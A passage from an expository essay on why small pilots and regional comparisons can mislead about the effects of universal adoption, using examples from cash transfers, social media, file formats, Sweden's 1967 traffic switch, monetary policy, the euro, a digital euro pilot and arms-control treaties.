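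No group had transfers in all its villages, so a forecast for full coverage has to extend the trend beyond two-thirds coverage. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* offers some support for this in its online appendix, which tested whether effects grew in a straight line with the amount of money nearby and could not reject a straight line for any of the ten main outcomes. But the test covers only amounts that some area received, so it cannot show whether the line continues to full coverage or whether businesses run out of spare time and equipment first.

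A programme for the whole of Kenya would differ in other ways too. The experiment's money came from foreign donors, so nobody in the area paid higher taxes to fund it. The money amounted to less than 0.1% of the national economy, too little to move the exchange rate or make the central bank respond. Regional comparisons in macroeconomics generally have this limitation. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about sending outside money to one poor region, but much weaker evidence about a national programme that Kenyans pay for themselves.

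### Every design needs an assumption about who affects whom

Crépon and colleagues assumed that job seekers in one area did not affect those in another. Some evidence supported this assumption, as only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it. If some of the harm crossed into areas without the programme, the comparison would have understated it. Egger and colleagues allowed effects to cross village boundaries, but they still had to assume that distant villages mattered less than nearby ones.

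Better statistics cannot remove the need for such assumptions. Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025) explain in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* that if anyone's treatment can affect anyone else, each of N people has 2ᴺ potential outcomes, and researchers see only one of them. In a town of 200 job seekers, the number of potential outcomes for each person has 61 digits.

Two towns could have identical outcomes under every list of who receives coaching except the one that includes everyone. When everyone is coached, employment stays the same in one town and collapses in the other. An experiment that left even one person uncoached would produce the same data in both towns, so no analysis of those data could show whether coaching everyone would make employment collapse.

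*Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing* (2017) formalizes this result. No method can give an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) of the universal effect if interference can take any form and the design either never treats everyone or always treats someone.

Researchers could get around this by tossing a coin and coaching everyone if it lands heads and no one if it lands tails, but the result would be of little use. Suppose half the town finds work either way, so the true effect of coaching everyone is zero. The standard unbiased method doubles the employment rate and counts it as positive after heads and negative after tails, so it would report a gain or a loss of 100 percentage points. These average to zero, but the researchers toss the coin only once, so their estimate is wrong by 100 points. The same work proves that, when interference can take any form,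 no method is guaranteed to approach the truth as the experiment grows.

Researchers have to rule out some kinds of interference between people. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* assumes that the average person interferes with a shrinking share of the population as the population grows. If that share stays fixed, even at a small value, the usual estimates may not converge. A market easily breaks this condition because one price connects every buyer and seller. The estimates may still converge if each person's influence on the price becomes weak enough, as it does in a very large market. But they then measure the effect of treating one more person, and are a poor guide to the effect of treating everyone.

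Careful design can help when each person affects only a few others. Suppose someone's outcome depends on whether that person and ten neighbours are treated. If researchers flip a separate coin for each person, they treat all eleven only once in 2,048 tries on average, so they rarely see anyone under the conditions of universal adoption. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) shows that this difficulty grows exponentially with the number of people who affect one another. It proposes designs in which researchers pick scattered people who share no neighbours, then treat or leave alone each person's whole neighbourhood together. The difficulty then grows much more slowly. In a single market, though, everyone is everyone else's neighbour, so the researchers have only one neighbourhood.

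### Learning from a single market

Saturation designs need many markets, but some changes reach all of them. If every country subsidised college degrees, employers could no longer hire from a labour market that the policy had not touched. Freely traded goods have close to a single world price. A policy in one province barely moves that price, but the same policy everywhere could move it a great deal. Researchers can then only compare the world before and after the change, and they face Popper's problem of tracing results to their causes. Some have therefore recently studied how much they can learn from one market.

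*Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (Munro, 2026) shows that researchers can learn a surprising amount if a known rule runs the market. Chile assigns children to public schools with an algorithm. Families rank the schools they want, and the algorithm sets a cutoff for each school. Each child gets the highest-ranked school on the family's list whose cutoff the child meets. If the government tells some families which schools are good, those families will apply to better schools and raise the cutoffs there, which may keep other children out. Families' lists affect other children only through a small set of cutoffs, and researchers know exactly how the algorithm determines those cutoffs from the lists.

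The researcher first estimates how the information changes the lists that families submit. Munro's method then reweights and adjusts the lists families actually submitted to work out what they would submit if all of them had the information, and what places the algorithm would then give them.

When competition for places was ignored, the information appeared to raise poor families' access to good schools by nearly 1.5 percentage points. With competition included, the gain from informing everyone was only 0.5 points. Informing selected families would have raised access by 1.8 points, so a government that wanted to help poor families would do better to stop well short of informing everyone.

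Munro assumes that a family's list depends only on whether that family has the information, which would fail if parents discussed it with each other. Munro also has to assume that receiving the information was as good as random among families with similar recorded characteristics, because the government did not choose recipients by lottery and families themselves reported whether they had received it. The 0.5-point figure applies to a fixed number of places at each school, but popular schools might expand over the following years. Munro could look up how the school system assigns places, but most labour markets have no published algorithm, so Heckman and colleagues had to build a model of how wages respond.

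*Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* (Menzel, 2025) studies what researchers can learn without knowing such a rule. In a large experiment on a network of people or firms, some will by chance have many treated neighbours and others few. Menzel treats these neighbourhoods as many overlapping local experiments inside one economy. Comparing them shows how outcomes would change if one neighbourhood's treatment changed while everything else stayed the same. This requires few assumptions about how people affect one another, but the answer holds only for the conditions the experiment created.

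Local effects sometimes add up to the universal effect, for example if everyone responds to their neighbours in the same way and in direct proportion. But some conditions are the same for everyone in the experiment, so no comparison within it can show what would happen if those conditions changed.

One of Menzel's examples can be put in terms of a school with 100 students. Twenty always smoke, and the other 80 smoke only if more than half of their schoolmates do. An anti-smoking campaign stops any of those 80 it reaches from smoking, whatever their friends do. If it reaches 40 of them, the other 40 keep smoking and the school has 60 smokers. If it reaches 60, fewer than half of the students still smoke, so the remaining 20 stop too, and only the 20 who always smoke are left. A researcher who then compared students the campaign had reached with similar students it had missed would measure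 no effect, because neither group would smoke. If the school dropped the campaign because of that result, all 100 students could end up smoking.

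## Networks and conventions that work only above a threshold

Economists speak of a network effect when a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it, as the telephone did. Conventions also depend on numbers, because people follow them mainly because others do. Examples include a date format and the side of the road people drive on. A pilot offers a new network or convention to only a few people, when it is least useful to them.

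### A better standard that fails its pilot

Suppose everyone in a country exchanges documents in an old file format, and engineers propose a new one. People can exchange files only with others who use the same format, so each format's value depends on how many people use it. If p is the share of people using the new format, it is worth 10p to each of its users, and the old one is worth 6(1 − p) to each of its users. Each person gets 6 now and would get 10 if everyone switched, so the universal effect is a gain of 4.

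Switching from the old format benefits an individual only if 10p is greater than 6(1 − p), so the adoption threshold is p = 6/16, or 37.5%.

| Share using the new format | Worth to each new user | Worth to each old user | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no one | 6 | 6 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| 37.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 100% | 10 | no one | 10 |

In a pilot with 5% of the population, scattered across the country, the new format is worth 0.5 to its users and the old one is worth 5.7 to everyone else. The organisers report a loss of 5.2 and drop the proposal, even though universal adoption would have made everyone better off. A pilot two or three times as large would still show a loss.

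The last column is also an example of Elster's foothill. The average falls until the switch reaches the threshold of 37.5% of the population, and returns to 6 only at 75%. Between those two points, people would switch voluntarily even though the country was still worse off than when it started.

The pilot can be used to estimate the value of universal adoption only if we know how the format's value grows with the number of users. If value is proportional to users, then 0.5 at 5% adoption implies 10 at 100%. If value stops growing once half the population has joined, universal adoption would be worth only 5, less than the old format. The pilot results would be the same in both cases.

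Real networks do get started, because some people want a new product however few others have it, and because engineers can build converters. If a converter gave each new user an extra 4(1 − p) from exchanging files with old users, the threshold would drop to about 17%. The 5% pilot would still fail, because new users would get 4.3 and old users 5.7.

### A product that people use and wish away

Social media may have the opposite problem, in which a product attracts each user but leaves users worse off as a group. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this among more than 1,000 students at American colleges. They asked students to name a price for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under different conditions, and gave them a financial reason to answer honestly. For example, a student who named a price for leaving on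 their own might later receive a random offer. The student would be paid and have to leave only if the offer met that price.

The average answers among current users were:

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| The student leaves after the researchers have asked the other participants on campus to leave too | wants $39 | wants $37 |
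| All participants on campus leave together, including the student | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

A trial that paid individuals to quit would measure only the top row, and its results would suggest that users value these platforms highly. The bottom row, where everyone leaves, has the opposite sign. The gap comes from the harm of being off a platform that everyone else uses. Taken at face value, the averages mean that a TikTok user would need $55 to leave alone but would pay $24 for everyone to leave, so being the only one to leave is $79 worse for that user than a campus where nobody uses TikTok. The corresponding figure for Instagram is $53.

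Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies, or other people staring at their phones. Users valued the apps less when everyone would lose them together, but the value stayed well above zero.

The result for TikTok is stronger than the one for Instagram. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that about 60% of TikTok users would have paid something for everyone to leave the platform, but only 46% of Instagram users would have. The order reversed when students were asked directly whether they would rather live in a world without the platform, with 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users saying yes. This reversal makes it hard to put much trust in the exact amounts.

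The students were also forecasting, since they put a price on a campus without TikTok before they had lived on one. The researchers had promised to carry out the joint departure only if they could recruit two-thirds of the university. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%, though those who thought it more likely were more in favor of everyone leaving. Only around half of the people who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually tired of social media.

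In the file-format game, nobody wants to go back once everyone has the better format. But the middle row of the table suggests that many students would be tempted to return to TikTok even if most of their friends had agreed to leave, so a joint departure from this trap might not last without enforcement.

The order in which people join matters for pilots too. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, people who join a small platform mostly do so because they like it. Later, as staying out becomes worse for people, some join who would rather the platform did not exist. An early trial would therefore recruit the people most likely to benefit.

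### What trials of lone quitters leave out

The debate about teenagers' mental health relies heavily on trials in which individuals stop using social media for a while. Felton objects that these trials change one person's behaviour for a few weeks, and that they study the effects of quitting when the alleged harm came from mass adoption.

Recruiting more of the same people would not help, because a trial of joining social media needs teenagers who have never used it, and a trial of quitting needs teenagers who already do. The difference may matter. According to ETV Bharat's *Delaying Children’s First Use Of Social Media May Protect Their Mental Health* (2026), researchers surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 and found that symptoms of anxiety and depression were more strongly linked to the age at which they started using social media than to whether they now had an account. This is only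 a correlation, and children who were already unhappy may have started earlier.

Other people's social media use can affect a girl who has quit in more ways than lost company and gloomier newspapers. Felton adds that her friends may show her posts on their phones, and that if social media has made them anxious, they may make her anxious too. Both effects would make quitting alone look less useful than quitting together. But some spillovers would reduce the harm of mass adoption. Widespread use may push companies to remove harmful posts, or create a market for apps that limit screen time.

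Critics of the social media hypothesis have a good deal of evidence. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) describes two large experiments before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only one week. The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.041. Either gain would move a person at the median to about the 52nd percentile. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a review that found no overall benefit or harm from giving up the platforms completely.

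Felton's argument about what the small trials missed is not evidence that social media harms teenagers, so people who blame social media still need evidence from larger groups. Felton thinks economic conditions have plausibly hurt teenagers too.

### Groups that quit together

To get that evidence, Felton proposes a cluster trial that would ideally encourage entire schools of children who have never used social media to stay off it for years.

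This works only if the cluster is fairly self-contained, as the file-format game shows. If a whole town adopts the new format and its residents exchange a share s of their files with one another, each resident gets 10s, while people elsewhere get about 6. The town therefore looks better than its neighbours only if s is above 60%. If s is 50%, residents get 5. None would want to go back to the old format alone, which would give them only 3, but the town still does worse than other towns, so the trial wrongly makes the new format look worse than the old one.

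A school might contain enough of a teenager's friendships to pass such a test, but it does not contain the newspapers or the platforms themselves, so a school-level trial would miss effects that work through them. Park and Yang (2026) similarly conclude in *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification* that in experiments where a treatment spreads both between acquaintances and through a whole market, a method that models only one channel recovers only that channel's effect.

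Felton cites early evidence from clusters of users, an unpublished trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani in which deactivating accounts seemed to help each person more when those around them were asked to do it too. *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health* (Yaputra, 2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 1,502 social media users in 30 Indonesian provincial capitals. But only about a third of the surrounding people complied, so the trial was far from a test of what happens when everyone leaves.

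Australia's national age limit for social media took effect on 10 December 2025 and requires large platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator is following more than 4,100 children and families for two years. Engadget's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* gives the results after three months. The share of under-16s with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. However, 81.5% still used at least one restricted platform, only slightly fewer than before, partly because people can watch YouTube and use some other platforms without an account.

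A separate study of 408 adolescents had similar results. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85% of the under-16s were still on restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or accounts belonging to friends and relatives. Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover.

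These figures measure the effects of a weakly enforced law, so they are poor evidence about a childhood without social media, which hardly any of the children had. Some of the activity also moved to messaging apps. Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026) reports that daily use of these apps rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Messaging apps might be better for teenagers than public feeds or might carry the same pressures, and the change in accounts doesn't show which.

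The share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, according to Engadget. This fits the idea of a trap, since the feeling should ease as friends leave if it depends on how many of them are online. But the law covered the whole country at once, so the regulator had no unaffected group of Australian under-16s to compare with. School holidays or publicity about the ban could also have contributed to the fall.

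CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* traces the ban to a plan for South Australia alone, which the national government quickly overtook. If the state had gone first, researchers might have had a better comparison, between its teenagers and those across the border, although both groups would have shared the same platforms and some of the same friends. Researchers can still compare countries, since Pew Research Center's *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (2026) counts seven that have brought in restrictions.

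The law may also become more informative over time. Children who were eight when it took effect could reach 16 without ever having had an account. If enforcement improves, comparing them with similar children abroad would come much closer to the long trial Felton wants of the effects of joining.

### Sweden changes sides

A rule about which side of the road to use mostly enforces itself, unlike an age limit, which has to be enforced against what many teenagers want to do. Nobody wants to drive on the left once the other cars are on the right. The hard part of changing sides is getting everyone to switch at the same time.

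Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which gave drivers a poor view when they overtook. Voters rejected switching to the right by about five to one in a 1955 referendum, but parliament voted for it in 1963.

Sweden could not safely have tested driving on the right with only some of its mainland drivers. If a share p of drivers had switched, two oncoming cars would have been on the same side of the road in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of encounters. A 5% pilot would have put almost one encounter in ten on a collision course, and the resulting deaths would not have shown how safe the roads would be once everyone had switched.

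The Swedish government did not need a pilot to learn whether right-hand traffic could work, because Norway and Denmark already used it. But it could not observe in advance several million people breaking a habit on the same morning, so it prepared what it could. Workers rebuilt junctions and installed new signs and signals under covers, bus companies acquired vehicles with doors on the other side, and a long publicity campaign taught people what to do. The authorities kept most private cars off the roads overnight before the change. Just before five in the morning on Sunday 3 September 1967, the remaining vehicles stopped, crossed to the right and waited until five.

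The feared increase in crashes did not happen. Police recorded about 125 road accidents on the first Monday, slightly fewer than on a usual Monday, and none was fatal. Road deaths fell from about 1,300 in 1966 to under 1,100 in 1967, but were back above 1,250 the next year. Most likely, people drove carefully while the arrangement was unfamiliar, helped by temporary speed limits, and relaxed as they got used to it. Anyone who stopped evaluating the change after three months could easily have credited driving on the right with saving lives, when most of the saving came from the transition itself.

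A region can change which side of the road it drives on separately if no road connects it to the rest of the country. Okinawa did so in 1978, when it moved from the right to the left to match the rest of Japan. Sweden could in principle have started with Gotland, an island in the Baltic, and learned something about how drivers adjust before switching the mainland.

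## Monetary regimes and what regional comparisons leave out

Gotland could have switched to driving on the right before the rest of Sweden, but it could not have tried out a different policy for the krona. The central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country, and mainlanders would have borrowed on the island if loans had been cheaper there. Gotland might have issued its own money instead, but that would have tested a currency for a small island that trades mostly with users of another currency.

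A monetary regime is a set of rules that works through the shared expectations of everyone who lives under it. People accept a banknote because they expect others to accept it, and firms set prices partly by guessing what the central bank will do next year. A regional pilot barely changes the common policy or these expectations.

### The missing intercept

Economists still use regions to study national policy, because a country has many regions but only one national economy. What they can learn this way depends on how a region's outcome responds to its own exposure to a policy and to everyone else's. Let xᵢ be region i's exposure, X the average exposure of all regions, and yᵢ the region's outcome:

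yᵢ = a + b·xᵢ + g·X + eᵢ

Here a is the outcome without the policy, and eᵢ represents local influences that average out to zero. The term g·X is the policy's effect on all regions alike, for example through a change in the national interest rate.

Subtracting region j's outcome from region i's gives b(xᵢ − xⱼ) plus the difference in local influences. The term g·X cancels because it is the same in both regions. Averaging over all regions instead gives a national outcome of a + (b + g)X. Raising every region's exposure from 0 to 1 therefore changes the national outcome by b + g, but comparing regions reveals only b.

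Suppose half the regions get a policy and the other half do not:

| | b | g | Change in regions with the policy | Change in regions without it | Gap between them | Effect if all regions had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different size | 1.5 | −0.6 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 | +0.9 |
| Different sign | 0.5 | −0.8 | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The second row could describe tax breaks that attract factories from neighbouring regions. The regions that offer them do better than the rest, but if every region offered them, no region would gain factories and all would lose revenue.

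Economists call this the missing intercept problem. On a graph of each region's outcome in a given year against its exposure, the slope of the line is b, and the intercept, the line's height at zero exposure, is a + g·X. In real data, the intercept also includes everything else that affected the whole country that year, such as a jump in oil prices.

Adding regions improves the estimate of the slope but does little to improve the estimate of the intercept, which captures effects common to all regions. *When Does N Buy Precision?* (2026) shows that how precisely researchers can estimate common effects depends on the number of time periods. To halve the error, they need about four times as many years of data, and few countries keep the same monetary system long enough to provide them.

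### Military spending in American states

*Fiscal Stimulus in a Monetary Union* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2014) estimated b for government spending in the United States. It used military contracts from 1966 to 2006, because world events drive most changes in the military budget and the contracts are spread unevenly across states. When national military spending rises by 1% of national output, military spending rises by more than 3% of state output in states such as California, but by less than 0.5% in states such as Illinois. When a state's military spending rose by 1% of its output relative to other states, its output rose by about 1.5% relative to theirs.

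This relative multiplier of 1.5 does not mean that a national programme would add $1.50 to output for every dollar spent. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cannot raise interest rates in California alone, but if spending rises across the country and pushes up prices, it can raise rates nationwide, which discourages other spending. Taxpayers in other states also help pay for the contracts, which could raise the regional figure, but this made only a small difference in Nakamura and Steinsson's main model.

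*Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) illustrates the central bank's role with regions that do not trade with each other. Each dollar of government spending in a region raises its output by a dollar and pushes up its prices. If there are 50 regions, spending in one of them raises average inflation by only a fiftieth of the local increase, so the central bank hardly reacts. When the government spends in all 50 regions, the central bank responds in full by raising interest rates, and people everywhere cut back. A comparison between regions gives a multiplier of 1 in either case, although the national multiplier is below 1.

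The missing term therefore depends on what the central bank does. In the models that Nakamura and Steinsson discuss, the national multiplier can fall to around 0.5 if the central bank responds strongly to inflation, and can exceed 2 if interest rates are stuck near zero. A regional estimate of b = 1.5 is compatible with both cases, but g would be about −1 in the first and more than +0.5 in the second.

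A regional estimate can still help economists choose between models. Simple models in which extra demand hardly affects output imply a regional multiplier much smaller than the 1.5 that Nakamura and Steinsson estimated, whatever the central bank does. Their estimate is therefore evidence against those models, even though it does not directly give the national multiplier.

### Finding the intercept elsewhere

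*The Missing Intercept* (Wolf 2023) proposes using national history to estimate the effect that these comparisons leave out, called the missing intercept. The method applies to policies that change private spending, such as sending cheques to households. Suppose a comparison of households shows that a round of cheques led directly to $40 billion of extra spending. The economist then looks for a period in which the government bought an extra $40 billion of goods and checks how much output rose. If output rose by $40 billion, the effects on everyone else's spending cancelled out, so the missing intercept is zero and the cheques also raised output by $40 billion. If output rose by only $28 billion, the missing intercept is −$12 billion.

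This works only if a dollar of private spending affects the economy in the same way as a dollar of public spending. In the model, households and the government must buy the same goods and borrow at the same interest rate, and the two kinds of spending must have the same effect on how much people want to work. The two episodes must also match in timing, financing and the central bank's response. Wolf finds a missing intercept close to zero for the 2008 US tax rebates.

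In a 2021 version of the same work, Wolf tested the method on simulated economies that broke its assumptions. Almost all the errors made the policy look more effective than it was, so Wolf treats the result as an upper bound. But the requirement about the central bank rules out using the method for a new monetary regime, because no past episode shows how people behave under a rule no central bank has tried.

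Matthes and colleagues rely more on statistics. They know from earlier research how much more military spending some states receive than others when the national military budget rises, and roughly how output in those states responds. If spending and output in many states move together in that pattern, a change in the military budget is probably the cause. They use the pattern to estimate the timing and size of these changes, and then examine how national output responded.

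When Matthes and colleagues applied the method to Nakamura and Steinsson's data, they estimated a national multiplier of 0.91, with a 90% range from 0.46 to 1.41. Their starting range, based on earlier studies, was 0.38 to 1.55, so forty years of data from every state narrowed it only modestly. The estimate also averages over the monetary policies in force during those years. The method gave clearer results for the effect of stock market wealth on jobs, for which they had quarterly data from individual counties.

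### When a new rule changes behaviour

In what economists call the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that even a perfect record of the past could mislead a government about a new policy. People act partly on what they expect policy to be, so changing the policy changes their behaviour, and relationships that held under the old policy may change too.

The best-known example concerns inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 6% when inflation matches what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of inflation above what they expected. For years people have expected 2% inflation, while actual inflation has varied between 0% and 4%, so unemployment has varied between 7% and 5%. An economist who extends this pattern will predict that steady inflation of 6% would reduce unemployment to 4%.

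That might happen in the first year. But once workers and firms expect 6% inflation, they build it into wages and prices. Unemployment then returns to 6%, and the country is left with higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps warned of this in the late 1960s, and in the 1970s many rich countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

The critique also applies to temporary trials. If a central bank announces that it will follow a new rule for two years and then return to the old one, people have little reason to change a ten-year loan contract or a career plan. The bank learns how people respond to a two-year interruption, but they may respond quite differently to a permanent change.

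Lucas did not show that every old relation breaks down, or how large the change will be when one does. A central bank that moves its interest rate by a quarter of a point within its usual range probably alters expectations very little, so past data are a fair guide to the effects. They are a much poorer guide to the effects of replacing several national currencies with one. Economists who study such changes build models from people's tastes and firms' technology, which they hope will stay the same under the new rules. They still have to make assumptions about how people form expectations.

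### The euro as an untested regime

On 1 January 1999, eleven European countries permanently fixed their exchange rates and handed monetary policy to the European Central Bank (ECB). No earlier currency union had combined so many large, rich economies under one central bank while leaving taxes and spending to national governments.

Instead of a trial, economists had the theory of optimum currency areas, which Robert Mundell began in 1961. If buyers switch from one country's cars to another country's machines and the two countries have separate currencies, the first country's currency can lose value, which makes its cars cheaper abroad. If they share a currency, the first country needs lower wages, workers who move to where the jobs are, or money from the other country's taxpayers. A common currency should therefore work best among countries that tend to boom and slump together, or that have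 flexible wages, mobile workers or a shared budget. By most of these standards, the future euro countries looked less suitable than the American states.

Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose argued in 1998 that countries might become suited to a common currency after adopting it. Using thirty years of data from industrial countries, they found that countries that traded more with each other tended to have more similar business cycles. If a common currency increased trade, it might therefore make its members' business cycles more similar, and a test before adoption would underestimate their readiness. Paul Krugman had argued that closer trade has the opposite effect because it lets regions specialise, as Detroit did in cars, so a fall in demand for one product hurts one region much more than the others.

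Evidence on how much a common currency increases trade was also hard to apply to the euro. In 2000, Rose estimated that countries sharing a currency traded about three times as much with each other as similar countries that did not. But most of the currency unions in his data involved small or poor economies. Early estimates of the euro's effect on trade between members were mostly increases of 5% to 15%. A smaller increase in trade could do less to align members' business cycles, which was the process that Frankel and Rose had described.

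For about ten years, the euro seemed to work well. Inflation stayed close to 2%, and investors lent to the Greek government at nearly the same interest rate as to the German one. Cheap credit helped Greece, Spain and Ireland grow quickly, but it also paid for housing booms or government deficits, and wages and prices there rose faster than in Germany. Someone evaluating the euro in 2007 would have counted the low interest rates as a benefit, although they were also encouraging the borrowing that later caused trouble.

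After the 2008 financial crisis, and after Greece admitted in late 2009 that its deficit was far larger than it had reported, investors began to doubt that every euro member could repay its debts and would keep the currency. Greece could not devalue, and its unemployment rate passed 27% in 2013. Spain and Ireland both ran budget surpluses in 2007, so careless budgets cannot explain the whole crisis. The Belgian economist Paul De Grauwe pointed out that Spain paid more to borrow in 2011 than Britain did, although its government had less debt relative to its economy. He argued that investors knew the Bank of England could always supply pounds, whereas Spain had no control over the supply of euros.

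In July 2012 the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the bank soon announced a programme to buy the bonds of troubled governments. Spanish and Italian borrowing costs fell sharply, although the ECB has never bought a bond under that programme. The promise worked because investors believed it, and a trial in one province could hardly have reproduced that belief about what the ECB would do for the whole euro area.

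Frankel and Rose were partly right, though more because of institutions than trade. During the crisis the members set up a permanent rescue fund and agreed on common supervision of large banks, which they had been unwilling to do before. Meanwhile, some countries had several years of very high unemployment. Nobody can say exactly how much of that was due to the euro, since the financial crisis would have hit Europe anyway. Comparing members with Sweden or Britain shows at best the effect of joining, given that the euro existed. It leaves out the effect on Europe of having a euro at all, which is part of the missing intercept.

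### What a digital euro pilot can test

The ECB now plans to test a change to the euro itself, a digital version that would let people hold electronic money issued by the central bank. Today they can hold only the central bank's banknotes and coins. Supporters of the digital euro want to make Europe less dependent on US credit cards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026).

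The pilot should begin in the second half of 2027. With help from 36 payment companies, staff at the ECB and 19 national central banks will use a trial version that works much like the planned currency but is not legal tender, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed*. Investimenti Magazine's *Euro digitale, il primo rapporto della BCE sui progressi* reports that about 40,000 users will make everyday payments for about a year. Some of these payments will be in the central banks' own shops and canteens, according to Mondo's *ECB ubrzava pripreme per digitalni evro*.

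Piloting a digital currency among central bank employees is a sensible way to find out whether payments go through, whether the app confuses people and whether it works offline. It can also give some idea of how often people use the currency once they have it. But central bank employees are an unusual group, and the public may respond differently. Nigeria offered its digital currency to the whole country in 2021, and a year later an International Monetary Fund study found that about 98.5% of wallets went unused in any given week.

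Low use would be disappointing but fairly harmless. A bigger risk for the ECB is that people move their deposits into digital euros all at once during a banking crisis. Banks lend out most of what depositors give them, so they could run short of cash. To prevent this, the ECB plans to limit how many digital euros each person can hold. The ECB's *Technical data on the financial stability impact of the digital euro* (2025) simulated a crisis in which every depositor moved as much as possible. With a limit of €500 per person, banks lost €156 billion in deposits. With a limit of €3,000, they lost €699 billion, or 8.2% of the money households keep in instant-access accounts.

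If each of the 40,000 people in the pilot held €3,000, the total would be €120 million, less than a five-thousandth of the amount in the simulation. Even if a banking crisis broke out during the pilot, they could all withdraw their money without weakening any large bank. They also would not have to worry about millions of other people doing the same, a worry that is a major cause of bank runs.

The ECB calls the simulated scenario highly unlikely and notes that nothing like it "has ever occurred" in the euro's history, so it could not check the results against a real episode. The simulation left out the ECB's own response, although the ECB would probably lend to banks or change its policy in such a crisis. It also assumed that people lost confidence in banks for reasons unrelated to the digital euro. By the logic of the Lucas critique, people might panic sooner if they knew they could move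 their savings to safety with a phone. The ECB (2023) has argued that a digital euro would not make runs on individual banks more likely, but that regulators would need to keep their existing safeguards against runs on the whole system.

The pilot is also too small to test monetary control. Digital euros would pay no interest, so the ECB expects people to want fewer of them when banks pay more on deposits. At full scale, a change in interest rates could therefore move large sums into or out of banks and affect how much they lend, but a year of canteen payments cannot show how large those sums would be.

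By early December 2026, European lawmakers had still not agreed on rules for the digital euro. ABC Color's *El BCE comenzará la prueba piloto del euro digital* (2026) reports that talks on 18 and 19 November ended without a deal, with the holding limit, banks' fees and shops' duty to accept the currency in dispute. The negotiators hope to finish by the end of the year, and the ECB says it could then issue the first digital euros in 2029. If they succeed, the law will come before the pilot, though the pilot may still influence how the ECB introduces the currency.

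## Security treaties whose effects need every major party

A treaty to give up a weapon or hold back a technology is harder to try out than a digital euro, where a pilot can at least show whether payments go through. If only some powers join, those outside gain an advantage, so the treaty can hurt its members even when restraint by all would help everyone. Such a treaty also succeeds when a rare event does not happen, and it may take centuries to be sure of that.

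### One, two or three powers

Suppose three rival powers are each building a dangerous weapon. As long as any of them continues, the danger lowers each power's payoff by 6. A power that continues also takes 2 from each rival that holds back.

| Powers holding back | Outcome for each that holds back | Outcome for each that continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | no one | −6 |
| One | −10 | −4 |
| Two | −8 | −2 |
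| Three | 0 | no one |

If one power holds back for a trial period, it falls from −6 to −10, a local effect of −4. If a second joins it, both are still worse off than before the trial, while the third has gained 4. They all reach 0 only when the third joins, so the universal effect is +6.

The trial measures only the disadvantage of holding back alone. The danger remains whatever the lone power does, so the measured loss would be 4 whether the danger's harm to each power was 6 or 600.

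With these numbers, no power would want to leave the complete treaty, because leaving would take it from 0 to −2. So the parties mainly need assurance that the others are complying. But if a power could take 4 from each rival that held back, a power that left would end up at +2, and the treaty would need penalties as well as inspections. Governments may disagree about which case they are in, because that depends on how bad they think the danger is.

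Real powers also start from unequal positions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Donald Trump wants a replacement that includes China. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* points out that China has little incentive to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. The three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their statement, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no limits on weapons. Vladimir Putin acknowledged that it would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

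One country, South Africa, has given up its nuclear weapons alone. It dismantled all six around 1990 and came to no obvious harm. But it had no nuclear rival nearby, and its main security fears were easing as Cuban troops left Angola. Its experience is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the United States disarmed alone, or if all nuclear powers disarmed.

### Three hundred quiet years

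Suppose all three powers do sign. If the risk of catastrophe is p in every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians rule out a value of p at 95% confidence if it would have given the observed record less than a 5% chance. The highest annual risk they cannot rule out is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Quiet years | Highest annual risk not ruled out |
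|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 77 | 3.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The 26% is the annual risk at which one decade in twenty would still pass without an event, not an estimate of the actual risk.

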